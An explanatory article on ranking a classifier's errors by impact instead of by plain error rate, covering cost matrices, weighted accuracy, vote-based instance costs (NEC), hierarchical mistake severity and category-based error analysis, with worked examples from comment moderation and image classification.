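# Ranking a classifier's errors by their impact rather than their average frequency

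## Why an average error rate hides which errors matter

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a medical classifier sorts scans into healthy and diseased. Practically all classifiers make mistakes. Developers usually summarize these mistakes with an error rate, a single percentage that counts every mistake equally. Ranking errors by impact means ordering individual mistakes by how much each one matters, so that the people who maintain the classifier can fix the worst ones first.

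### Counting errors

To build a classifier, developers collect items that people have already labeled by class, then split them into a training set for fitting the classifier and a test set for measuring it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the convention as allowing any method on the training set and ranking models by their results on the test set. Because the test items are new to the classifier and ideally come from the same source as the items it will classify in use, few mistakes on the test set are a reason to expect few mistakes later.

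The correct class attached to an item is its reference label. For comments, people usually supply this label. In the public datasets behind *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), for instance, human annotators marked sentences as toxic or not toxic. Annotators often disagree, in which case a majority vote commonly settles the label. A classifier's output is therefore wrong only relative to somebody's standard. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, measure moderation decisions against the platform's own policy and say explicitly that this is not an external truth. Some reference labels are themselves mistaken or debatable, which is called label noise, and a correct output can then look like an error.

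Many classifiers also produce a confidence score, the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer. A comment filter might output 0.97 for "toxic", and the operator chooses the score above which the site removes a comment. A wrong answer with a high score is a high-confidence error. The score does not measure the consequences of a mistake, so even a high-confidence error can be minor, for example if nobody would have read the comment.

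A classifier's error rate is the share of test items it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* (2002) treats the error rate as a special case of cost. If every correct answer has a cost of zero and every mistake has a cost of one, the average cost equals the error rate. Comparing classifiers by error rate alone therefore assumes that all mistakes are equally costly.

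The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, object that literal accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much rarer than the other, and that the Act doesn't specify which reference labels or dataset to use. The reporting templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require platforms to report accuracy along with precision (the share of flagged items that deserved flagging) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught).

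Platforms' first transparency reports in the common format under the Digital Services Act came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its moderation of user content, while Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. Accuracy can be high even when recall is low because rule-breaking content is rare. If one comment in a hundred breaks the rules, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

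Precision and recall reveal that weakness because they measure wrongful removals and misses separately, but they still give every error within each group the same weight. A missed death threat lowers recall as much as a missed playground insult. The Commission's templates do require some measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content, but that figure describes the whole service, not individual mistakes.

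### Two filters with the same error rate

Suppose a news site tests two comment filters on the same 10,000 comments. Each filter either keeps a comment or removes it, and each makes 500 errors.

Some of those errors fall on borderline comments and some on clear-cut ones. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, use annotators' votes to tell the two apart. If ten annotators split 6–4 over whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, but if they vote 10–0, the wrong answer is a plain failure. The site might count an error on a borderline comment as 1 and an error on a clear-cut one as 10. A number like this, which expresses how bad it is to misclassify a particular item, is called an instance-level cost.

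| | Borderline errors (cost 1 each) | Clear-cut errors (cost 10 each) | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 450 | 50 | 5% | 950 |
| Filter B | 495 | 5 | 5% | 545 |

The error rates are equal, and Filter A does about 1.7 times as much harm.

The figure of 10 is made up, but Filter A comes out worse at any weight above 1. If a clear-cut error has weight *w* and every other error has weight 1, Filter A's total is 450 + 50*w* and Filter B's is 495 + 5*w*, a difference of 45(*w* − 1). The site can therefore choose between these two filters by agreeing only that clear-cut errors are worse than the others, without knowing the right weight. The size of the difference does depend on *w*. At *w* = 2 the totals are 550 and 505, which gives little reason to switch.

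When the error rates differ, which filter is worse can depend on *w*. If the developers of Filter A retrain it and remove 100 of its borderline errors, it makes 400 errors to Filter B's 500, an error rate of 4% against 5%. Its total cost is still much higher, at 850 against 545. However, the retrained filter is worse only if a clear-cut error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a borderline one. An error rate can therefore favour the more harmful classifier, and whether it does in a given case may depend on a value of *w* that somebody has to justify.

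The costs also change which errors are most worth fixing. In the original Filter A, the 50 clear-cut errors are a tenth of all errors but account for 500 of the 950 units of cost, so correcting them would do more good than correcting the other 450. But a developer who reads 20 of Filter A's errors at random should expect to see only two clear-cut ones, and one who reads 20 of Filter B's has about a four-in-five chance of seeing none.

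The error rate is still the right summary when mistakes are about equally harmful. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the goal is to avoid the worst failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a system trained for average performance may still have a poorly controlled chance of rare and very harmful behaviour.

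Most applications lie between those extremes. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives the example of a search engine. Users may forgive a mediocre result for "apple pie recipe", but someone who types "youtube" wants one particular site and may lose trust in a search engine that doesn't return it. Ng treats poor performance on a whole slice of the data as a separate problem. A slice is a describable group of items, such as loan applications from one minority group. Either problem can occur without the other, because a classifier can make a disastrous error on a slice where it otherwise does well, or have a high error rate on a slice without making any disastrous errors there.

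### Peer models

Filters A and B do the same task, so the site can check each against the other. When the site ranks Filter A's errors, Filter A is the target classifier and Filter B is a peer model, which is another model that does the same task and whose answers people can compare with the target's. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* uses the term "competing models" for a closely related idea and studies cases where such models give conflicting answers on the same comment.

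Two filters with the same error rate can still give different answers. If Filters A and B never err on the same comment, they disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 comments. If their errors overlap as much as the totals allow, they share 450 borderline and 5 clear-cut errors and disagree on only 90 comments. In either case, Filter B correctly classifies at least 45 of the 50 clear-cut comments that Filter A gets wrong, because Filter B makes only 5 clear-cut errors itself. Comparing a filter with a peer can therefore help find its serious mistakes, but it does so reliably here only because Filter B happens to be good at clear-cut comments.

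### Four meanings of an error that matters

The impact of an error is how much that particular error matters, and the word is empty until somebody names the measure. The two-filter example quietly merges two measures, since it sets the cost by how clear-cut the comment is. Kang and Mussmann, who derive costs from votes in some of their datasets, caution that agreement among annotators need not track importance, and that a unanimous vote may reflect a bias that all the annotators have in common. Researchers use "impact" or a near synonym for at least four different things:

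- **Cost.** The error does a lot of damage to someone.
- **Clear-cutness.** The answer is plainly wrong to any person who looks at it.
- **Distance between classes.** The classifier confuses two classes that lie far apart.
- **Avoidability.** A comparable model would have got the item right.

Errors can differ in how far they fall from the correct class only when there are more than two classes, so imagine a filter that sorts comments into four ordered grades. The site leaves acceptable comments up, hides rude ones behind a click, removes abusive ones, and removes threatening ones and immediately alerts a member of staff. The filter misclassifies all four of the invented comments below.

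| Comment | Filter's grade | Reference label | Peer models' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of us know which gym you go to, you clown." | abusive | threatening | abusive |
| "You legend, this killed the bug that was murdering my laptop." | rude | acceptable | rude |
| "See you Saturday. You're finished." | threatening | acceptable | threatening |
| "Typical landlord logic." | rude | acceptable | acceptable |

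The error on the gym comment could do the most harm, because if the writer means it, a person is in danger and no staff member has received an alert. The error looks minor on the other three measures. The filter is one grade off, the peers make the same mistake, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether the comment is a threat or bluster.

Any person would immediately see that the laptop comment is a thank-you, but the filter and similar models all flag it because of the words "killed" and "murdering". The error does almost no harm, since someone only has to click once to read the compliment. Looking for disagreements between models would not reveal this obvious mistake, because they all make it.

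A filter grades the comment "See you Saturday" three grades away from its reference label, the largest gap the scale allows. For ordered classes, *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) mentions the average gap between class numbers as a typical cost. But suppose six annotators took the comment for banter before a football match and four took it for a threat, so the label is debatable, and the member of staff who gets the alert restores the comment within a minute. The error then does little harm despite the large distance, and the filter's peers did no better.

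That leaves the landlord comment, which only the target misgrades. Because comparable models grade it correctly, the fault is specific to the target, and its developers could presumably fix it. The error otherwise matters little, because the annotators were nearly evenly split, the two grades are adjacent, and the only consequence is that readers must click to see a mild complaint.

In practice the four measures often agree. For example, leaving up an explicit death threat that every other filter on the market would have removed is an error that scores high on all of them. But ranking errors by one measure doesn't rank them by the others, and two lists of "the worst errors" may have few entries in common because their makers meant different things by "worst".

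### What a ranking has to settle

Anyone who wants to order a classifier's errors by impact faces three questions.

1. **How should one score the impact of a single error?** In the two-filter example the costs of 1 and 10 came from nowhere. Real costs have to come from somewhere, such as money lost, annotators' votes or the distance to a threshold, and different sources can produce different rankings.

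2. **How can one find the high-impact errors with few human labels?** The example assumed reference labels for all 10,000 comments. On fresh comments there are none, and people have to read a comment before anyone knows whether the filter got it wrong. A person who read the 10,000 in random order would reach the first of Filter B's five clear-cut errors at about the 1,667th comment on average. Comparison with peer models and deliberate search are both attempts to get there sooner.

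3. **Do high-impact errors differ in kind from ordinary ones?** If most of Filter A's 50 clear-cut errors involved, say, threats written in dialect, its developers could collect more examples of that sort and remove many of the errors at once. If the 50 looked just like the other 450 apart from their cost, a ranking would still show which mistakes to correct first, but it would give the developers no particular cause to go after.

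## How to put a number on the impact of a single error

The two-filter example used made-up impact values of 1 and 10. The simplest replacement is one fixed value for each type of mistake, applied every time that mistake occurs.

### One price for each type of error

A two-class classifier makes a false positive when it flags an item it should have left alone, and a false negative when it misses an item it should have flagged. A cost matrix lists a cost for every combination of predicted class and true class. The rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to use the probability of each class to calculate the expected cost of each possible prediction, then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Elkan also explains how to avoid matrices that make no economic sense. At a minimum, a wrong prediction has to cost more than the right one for the same item.

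*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures the impact of an error in syphilis testing by how bad the resulting treatment decision is. It rates a missed infection as 10 to 100 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, and uses a ratio of 30 for illustration. If an unneeded treatment counts as a loss of 1, a missed infection then counts as a loss of 30. For a patient whose probability of infection is *p*, the expected loss is 30*p* without treatment and 1 − *p* with it, so treating is better whenever *p* is above 1/31, or about 3%. The threshold is about 9% if the ratio is 10 and about 1% if it is 100. The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable near the threshold, so about 3% of the patients who receive a score of 3% should be infected.

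To score a whole classifier with such prices, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, define weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = (*w* × true positives + (1 − *w*) × true negatives) ÷ (*w* × all positives + (1 − *w*) × all negatives)

The weight *w* is the cost of a false negative divided by the sum of the two error costs. When the two costs are equal, the formula gives ordinary accuracy. If every error of the same type has the same cost, the classifier with the highest weighted accuracy provably has the lowest total cost.

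Their worked example has 100 items, of which 20 are positive. One classifier never flags anything and is 80% accurate. Another finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the first classifier's weighted accuracy is 31% and the second's is 71%. At the syphilis ratio of 30 to 1, they would be 12% and 74%.

Often nobody knows how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but people can say which of two outcomes they would prefer, and Lombardo and colleagues turn such preferences into limits on this ratio. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are positive, and an organization would rather have a classifier that finds all 50 and raises 570 false alarms than one that never flags anything. Then 50 misses are worse than 570 false alarms, so one miss is more than 11.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose it would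 also rather have 30 misses and 570 false alarms than flag everything, which produces 950 false alarms. Then 30 misses are less bad than the 380 additional false alarms, so the ratio is below 12.7. The range is this narrow partly because of the hypothetical classifiers chosen, and other choices would give other limits.

Fixed weights for each type of error are poorly suited to ranking individual errors, because all errors of the same type tie. A clinic that used them might rank every missed infection above every unneeded treatment, but it would have no way to order the errors within either group.

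Average costs can also give a wrong total. Lombardo and colleagues simulated a company that tries to predict which customers will leave, where the cost of missing a departing customer depends on that customer's revenue. Weighted accuracy, calculated from average costs, usually ranked the outcomes in much the same order as the true total cost. The rankings stopped agreeing when 2% or fewer of the customers brought in 60% or more of the revenue. The total then depends mostly on whether the classifier gets a handful of customers right, which a count of misses doesn't show.

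### A cost for each item

For some tasks, the cost of an individual error can be read from existing records. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, and a false alarm takes up an investigator's time. Comment moderation has no comparable records. Kang and Mussmann propose a way to derive instance-level costs for such tasks, mainly from how clear-cut each item is.

They start from regret, a standard quantity in decision theory. Suppose the news site receives one reward for removing a particular comment and a different reward for keeping it. The site's regret is the reward for the better action minus the reward for the action it took. If it chose the better action, the regret is zero.

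Let Δ be the reward for removing the comment minus the reward for keeping it. The sign of Δ gives the correct class, since a positive Δ means the site should remove the comment. Its size, |Δ|, is the reward lost by misclassifying the comment, so an error hardly matters when |Δ| is close to zero.

Adding up the regret over a test set gives a total in arbitrary units. Kang and Mussmann therefore divide it by the largest total possible, which is what a filter would incur by getting everything wrong. The result is normalized excess cost, or NEC:

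NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the misclassified items) ÷ (sum of |Δ| over all items)

NEC runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. If all items have the same cost, NEC equals the error rate. If costs differ only by type of error, NEC equals one minus the weighted accuracy, so the classifier with 74% weighted accuracy at the syphilis ratio has an NEC of 26%.

The formula needs a value of Δ for every item, and Kang and Mussmann describe three sources for it. When several annotators have voted on each item, they use the logarithm of the ratio of votes, with one added to each side so that a unanimous vote doesn't produce an infinite cost:

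Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1))

When the label comes from a measurement and a cut-off, Δ is the measurement's distance from the cut-off. For example, if doctors diagnose hypertension at a systolic blood pressure of 130, Δ is 1 for a patient at 131 and 40 for a patient at 170. When there is only one annotator, they can rate each item on a scale, and Δ is the rating's distance from the midpoint.

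The four comments below each have ten votes on whether they are toxic. A filter that gets exactly one of them wrong has an error rate of 25%, whichever one it is.

| Votes (toxic–not toxic) | Reference label | Δ | Cost | NEC if only this comment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | toxic | 2.40 | 2.40 | 40% |
| 9–1 | toxic | 1.61 | 1.61 | 27% |
| 6–4 | toxic | 0.34 | 0.34 | 6% |
| 1–9 | not toxic | −1.61 | 1.61 | 27% |

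The costs add up to 5.95. An error on the 6–4 comment accounts for 0.34 of that, or about 6%, while an error on the 10–0 comment accounts for about 40%. The 9–1 and 1–9 comments have equal costs because the formula treats a wrongful removal and a miss alike. A cost matrix, by contrast, distinguishes the two types of error but ignores everything else.

Kang and Mussmann tried two alternatives to the logarithm, the plain vote margin and a weight based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the vote is. On Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, the same classifier's NEC was 1.76% with the logarithm, 1.63% with the margin and 0.86% with entropy. Entropy gives ambiguous items less relative weight than the logarithm does, although their appendix attributes the low entropy figure to entropy giving them more. An error on a 10–0 comment counts about 7 times as much as an error on a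 6–4 comment with the logarithm and about 29 times as much with entropy, so errors on ambiguous comments add very little to the entropy total.

If every item has the same number of votes, all three formulas rank individual errors in the same order, so the choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranked list. If the number of votes varies, the order can differ between formulas. The logarithmic formula gives a 3–0 vote an impact of 1.39 and a 9–1 vote an impact of 1.61, because three votes are weaker evidence than ten. The vote margin ranks the 3–0 vote higher.

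### How NEC compares with the error rate

Kang and Mussmann calculated both figures for classifiers on four real datasets. The table shows the results for their simpler models. The model for the health data is a set of decision trees, and the others learn only a small final step on top of ready-made features.

| Dataset and question | Source of the costs | Error rate | NEC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
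| Jigsaw: is the comment toxic? | annotators' votes | 5.3% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Turkey: is the bird in the photo injured? | annotators' votes | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| NHANES: does the person have hypertension? | distance from the cut-off | 21.7% | 14.8% | 1.5 |
| iNaturalist: is the plant wild? | a language model's rating | 11.7% | 10.4% | 1.1 |

The ratio in the last column is the average impact of misclassifying an item, taken over all items, divided by the average over only the items the classifier got wrong. The Jigsaw filter's errors therefore have about a third of the impact of an error on an average comment, so most of them are on comments that people also disagree about. This fits earlier work that Kang and Mussmann cite, in which Nie and colleagues collected 100 annotations per item on a language task. They found that models were almost always right on items where people agreed and no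 better than chance on items where they didn't.

The small gap on iNaturalist is harder to interpret. The costs there came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which rated each photo from "indisputably wild" to "indisputably cultivated". To find out whether such ratings resemble human votes, Kang and Mussmann compared a language model's costs with costs from human votes on samples from the other two image and text datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.249 on 300 turkey photos and 0.087 on 500 Jigsaw comments. A correlation of 0.087 is close to useless for ranking errors. Costs unrelated to a classifier's errors would, on average, give an NEC equal to the error rate. The ratio of 1.1 could therefore mean that the classifier errs about as often on clear plants as on unclear ones, or that the ratings are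 a poor measure of which plants are clear.

Developers who switch from the error rate to NEC would mostly choose the same models. Across the models and training methods in the study, a model with fewer errors nearly always had a lower NEC as well, and the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.95 to 0.98.

One exception appears in the Jigsaw results. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.34% and an NEC of 1.76%. RoBERTa, a neural network further trained on the comments, had an error rate of 4.73% and an NEC of 1.78%. Replacing the simple classifier with RoBERTa would remove about one error in nine but leave the NEC, the clear-cutness measure, almost unchanged.

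NEC correlates much less with measures that weight errors by class. On Jigsaw, its rank correlation was 0.41 with balanced accuracy, which weights the toxic and non-toxic classes equally, and 0.02 with F2, which favours catching toxic comments over avoiding false alarms. This is because the rarer class in these datasets tends to contain the more ambiguous items. People disagree more about toxic comments than about harmless ones, so the average missed toxic comment gets less weight than the average wrongful removal. Weighting errors by votes alone would nearly reverse the priorities of a site that cares most about missed abuse.

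### Training on the costs

Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of training the classifier to avoid high-impact errors. They gave high-impact items more weight in training, showed them to the model more often, discarded all but the highest-impact items, and trained models to predict Δ itself. They also tested four established methods.

None of these consistently beat ordinary training. Weighting items by cost reduced NEC on the turkey photos from 4.2% to 3.6% but raised it on iNaturalist from 10.4% to 11.1%, and made little difference on the other two real datasets. Focal loss, one of the established methods, raised NEC on the real datasets above 80% at its stronger settings. It gives less weight to items the model already classifies confidently, which tend to be the clear-cut, high-cost ones.

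Kang and Mussmann suggest that cost-weighted training helps when a model can predict the costs from the items themselves. On an artificial dataset they built with almost entirely predictable costs, weighting cut NEC from 0.5% to 0.4%. The iNaturalist results also fit this explanation, since weighting helped there once they retrained the whole network, which may have let it learn features related to cost. But they did not measure predictability directly, so their explanation is still a conjecture.

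Letting the classifier abstain on the items it was least confident about was simpler and worked better. NEC on the remaining items generally fell on all five datasets, though people would still have to decide the skipped items.

### Distance in a class hierarchy

Votes and cut-offs work for yes-or-no questions. With hundreds of classes, an answer can be more or less wrong, and researchers often use a tree of classes to measure how wrong it is. In a tree of image classes, "car" and "bus" might both sit under "vehicle", while "car" and "rose" meet only at the root. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) defines the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest point in the tree where the predicted class and the true class meet. Impact here means distance between classes. Researchers can also use this distance to compare two models' answers without a reference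 label.

They applied the measure to well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes come from WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged as a hierarchy. Newer networks made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but the distribution of severity among those mistakes had hardly changed.

Bertinetto and colleagues then trained networks to make milder mistakes, using loss functions that penalize an answer more the further it is from the true class. On a dataset with 608 ImageNet classes, the average severity of a mistake fell from 6.97 under standard training to 6.58 with a strong setting of one such method, but the error rate rose from 31.6% to 37.2%. They describe this as a trade-off between the number of mistakes and their severity.

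Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) object in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the better mistakes are largely an illusion. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes, all of height 5, so their average severity is 5. If it makes the same 100 mistakes plus another 100 of height 1, the average falls to (500 + 100) ÷ 200 = 3, although the classifier has fixed nothing and got 100 more items wrong. The average falls whenever the extra mistakes are, on average, milder than the existing ones.

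A count of mistakes at each level of severity showed that the networks trained to make milder mistakes made about as many severe ones as the standard network, plus many additional mild ones.

Averaging over all test items, with a severity of zero for every correct answer, fixes this. With 1,000 test items, the average in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as it should. Similarly, in the results of Bertinetto and colleagues, average severity over all images was 2.20 with standard training and 2.45 with the strong setting, so the network with the milder mistakes did more total harm by this measure. On a second dataset, of plant and animal species, their gentler settings lowered the average slightly, from 1.07 with standard training to 1.03, at the same error rate. Karthik and colleagues, who trained somewhat stronger baselines, found no earlier method that significantly beat standard training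 on this average.

This objection does not apply to NEC. The denominator of NEC is the cost of the whole test set, which stays the same no matter how many mistakes the classifier makes, so an extra mistake can never lower NEC.

Karthik and colleagues propose leaving the training unchanged and applying Elkan's rule afterwards, with the heights in the tree as the cost matrix. Suppose a network gives "rose" a probability of 0.40, "tulip" 0.05, "bus" 0.35 and "car" 0.20. The two flowers meet at height 1, as do the two vehicles, and a flower and a vehicle meet at height 2. The expected severity of answering "rose" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.15. For "bus" it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.10. The rule therefore picks "bus", even though "rose" is the most probable single class, because the two vehicles have a combined probability of 0.55.

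The rule provably never changes the answer when one class has a probability above 0.5. Modern networks are usually that confident, so the rule reduced the severity of top answers only marginally. It mainly affected the runners-up, which moved much closer to the true class.

### Who draws the tree

The heights reflect the impact of an error only if the hierarchy is organized with that impact in mind. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is far worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet arranges nouns by meaning, so its heights don't account for the harm a car could do by confusing them.

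In *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) argue that the severity of an error depends on the application. In a DNA application, confusing a house cat with a dog may be worse than confusing it with a jaguar, because house cats and jaguars are more closely related. For an animal-control camera, confusing it with a jaguar is worse. They therefore let the tester arrange the classes in a tree and weight its branches, and they give each wrong answer partial credit based on the weighted path between it and the true class.

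The choice of weights can change which model looks better. Lanus and colleagues compared two invented models with the same accuracy. The cautious one tends to answer too generally, for example "feline" for a house cat, and the aggressive one tends to answer too specifically. On one of their metrics, the cautious model scored 0.89 and the aggressive model 0.74 when most of the weight was near the bottom of the tree. When most of the weight was near the top, they scored 0.96 and 0.98.

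Some combinations ranked the models in the wrong order. Under another of the scores, with the weight near the bottom, a model built to give the most distant answer possible scored 0.77, while the cautious model scored 0.62. The tests used only invented models, so they don't show how often such reversals would happen with real classifiers.

When the tree stays fixed, weighting errors by severity rarely changes which model ranks first. Bertinetto and colleagues recount that the organizers of the ImageNet competition once scored entries by both hierarchical distance and plain error, found that the two gave the same order, and dropped the hierarchical score. Kang and Mussmann's correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 is a similar result for a different kind of impact. In both cases the weights have little effect on the choice between models, but they can still be used to sort one model's mistakes from mild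 to severe.

### Whether agreement tracks importance

Vote-based costs assume that annotators agree most about the items that matter most. Kang and Mussmann argue that this assumption need not hold exactly, and that NEC is more informative than the error rate as long as the costs are in the right order. Someone ranking errors needs to know whether that order is right, but their experiments do not compare the vote-based costs with any independent measure of harm. A more direct check is possible for photographs, because experts have reviewed ImageNet mistakes one by one and judged how serious they were.

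The order is wrong for some comments. Annotators might well split 6–4 over the gym comment from the four-grade example, which would give it a cost of 0.34. A crude insult that all ten annotators call toxic would have a cost of 2.40, seven times as much, although it puts nobody in danger. The votes measure how obvious the answer is, and some dangerous messages are worded so that it isn't obvious.

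The choice of annotators also matters. Kang and Mussmann warn that calling ambiguous items "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on items that are difficult because they affect marginalized groups, whose views may be under-represented among the annotators.

Suppose a comment contains a phrase that only members of one minority recognize as a slur, and that annotators from that minority vote "toxic" while everyone else votes "not toxic". If eight of the ten annotators belong to the minority, the reference label is "toxic" and missing the comment has an impact of 1.10. If four do, the label is "not toxic" and wrongly flagging the comment has an impact of only 0.34. If only one does, the label is still "not toxic", but the impact of flagging it rises to 1.61. A filter's decision to remove the comment would then rank near the top of the list of serious errors, even though the people the slur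 insults would want it removed.

Kang and Mussmann recommend that annotators be diverse in the ways that matter for the task, and that anyone who publishes cost-weighted results report who the annotators were. Before using agreement as a cost, developers should also check whether it is systematically lower for items that concern a particular group. If it is, the apparent ambiguity may be a sign of bias.

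They also allow outside information about harm to replace the votes or be combined with them. For instance, the news site could multiply each error's vote-based impact score by a factor for the harm that error might cause. The gym comment would then rank above the crude insult if the site judged a possible threat to be a little over seven times as harmful as an insult.

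## Standard error analysis: counting errors by category

To decide which errors to fix, developers usually read a sample of the classifier's mistakes, sort them into categories and start with the largest. This approach measures a category's impact by the number of errors it contains, without considering how much harm each error does.

### Reading and tagging a sample

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a teaching text for people who build machine-learning products, Ng (2022) recommends collecting about 100 misclassified items from a development set. A development set contains labelled items that developers consult while improving a classifier, so that they can reserve the test set for the final measurement. The developer reads each error and tags it in a spreadsheet with a column for each category. For a cat detector, the columns might be "dog", "great cat" and "blurry". The developer usually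 thinks of new categories while reading, and can give one item several tags, such as "great cat" and "blurry" for a blurry photo of a lion.

Developers count the tags because a category's share of the errors limits how much fixing it can help. Suppose the cat detector has an error rate of 10%, and an engineer proposes a month of work on dog photos. If 5 of the 100 errors are dog photos, classifying every dog correctly would only reduce the error rate to 9.5%. If 50 are, it could fall to 5%. Ng calls this limit a ceiling. He adds that when setting priorities, developers also have to consider how much of a category they can realistically fix and how much work it would take.

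His rule of thumb is that reading 20 errors gives a rough sense of the main categories and reading 100 gives a very good one. Reading 100 errors at a minute each takes less than two hours, but finding that many takes about 2,000 labelled items if the classifier has a 5% error rate.

Some apparent errors are label noise, and Ng suggests giving these their own column. In his example, 0.6% of all items count as errors only because their labels are wrong. These make up 6% of the errors when the error rate is 10%, so correcting them can wait, but they are worth correcting when the error rate is 2% and they make up 30%. He also warns that checking only the items counted as errors biases the measured accuracy, since the classifier and the label can agree on a wrong answer.

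### When costs change the order

Suppose the news site tags all 500 of Filter A's errors and keeps the made-up weights of 1 for a borderline error and 10 for a clear-cut one. The 50 clear-cut errors are all plainly worded threats.

| Category | Errors | Share of errors | Total cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 250 | 50% | 250 | 26% |
| Misspellings | 200 | 40% | 200 | 21% |
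| Plainly worded threats | 50 | 10% | 500 | 53% |

Sarcasm ranks first by count and threats rank last. Fixing every sarcasm error would halve the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, while fixing every missed threat would only reduce it to 4.5%. The ceiling argument works equally well with costs, but the order reverses. Fixing every sarcasm error would reduce the total cost from 950 to 700, while fixing every missed threat would reduce it to 450. Catching just half of the missed threats would reduce the total cost as much as fixing every sarcasm error.

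Weighting errors by impact moves threats above misspellings in the ranking if a missed threat is more than 4 times as bad as an ordinary error, and above sarcasm if it is more than 5 times as bad.

Ng addresses this problem through the choice of metric rather than in the tally. He describes a cat app whose more accurate classifier occasionally lets a pornographic image through, which makes it unacceptable as a product. He advises changing the metric to penalize those images heavily. A team that did so would have reason to weight its error categories in the same way.

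A small sample makes high-impact categories harder to judge. A random sample of 100 of Filter A's 500 errors should contain about 10 threats, and about 95% of such samples contain between 5 and 15. Each threat has an impact of 10, so the estimated share of total impact due to threats ranges from 34% with 5 threats to 64% with 15. With 5, threats would rank slightly behind sarcasm.

A sample may miss rarer categories altogether. If 5 of the 50 threats include the victim's address, about a third of samples of 100 errors will contain none of those five. Ng has seen people read as many as 500 errors, but the site would need to label all 10,000 comments to find that many. The site could instead sample likely high-impact errors more heavily, provided it corrected the counts for this afterwards.

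### The case for counting

Counting errors has some advantages over ranking them by impact. In a random sample, every error is equally likely to be selected, so each category's expected share of the sample equals its share of all errors. Counting also takes an afternoon and doesn't require anyone to justify estimates of impact first.

Categorizing errors also points towards a remedy, because the errors in a category have something in common. Sorting Filter A's errors by impact would put the 50 threats at the top, but someone would still have to read them to notice that they are all plainly worded threats. An error with a very high impact might also be unlike the others, in which case correcting it would do little for future comments. The site can tag the errors first and then add up the impact of each category, as in the table above, to see both which errors matter most and what they have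 in common.

### Severity within a category

In *Challenge AI's Mind*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018) built Challenge.AI, a tool that combines error categories with a severity score. They first interviewed five developers at an IT company who had experience with sentiment analysis, the task of classifying sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

One of the five, a product manager, said that errors can have "different impact". She said users who see a negative sentence marked as positive will think the model is terrible, but they can understand why it might mark an ambiguous positive sentence as neutral. Her examples combine two measures of impact, the distance between the classes and how clear-cut the sentence is. Another developer said that an error isn't severe if people find the sentence ambiguous too.

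Challenge.AI gives each error this score:

severity = ½ × human agreement + ½ × model confidence

Human agreement is the share of annotators who voted with the majority. If all five annotators agree and the model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the severity is 0.95. If only three agree and the probability is 0.6, the severity is 0.6.

The formula measures how clear-cut a sentence is and how confident the classifier is, but leaves out the distance between classes that the product manager mentioned. Marking a negative sentence as positive gets the same score as marking it as neutral if the votes and confidence are the same. Confidence can also outweigh how clear-cut the sentence is. An error on a sentence with a 3–2 vote and a probability of 0.95 scores 0.775, while an error on a sentence with a 5–0 vote and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.75.

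The tool shows a bar for each category, divided into high, middle and low severity. One developer noticed that the three levels were roughly equal in most categories, but that most errors on questions were high-severity. She suggested adding a feature that detects whether a sentence is a question. This illustrates how severity can direct attention to a category, but provides little evidence that using severity improves a classifier. The study involved five developers and one sentiment model. The errors came from sentences that crowd workers wrote to fool the model, so the size of each category partly reflects what the workers were asked to write.

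The interviews also suggest that developers may read far fewer errors than Ng recommends. Before using the tool, the developers received 200 misclassified sentences from Twitter, and each read only about a dozen.

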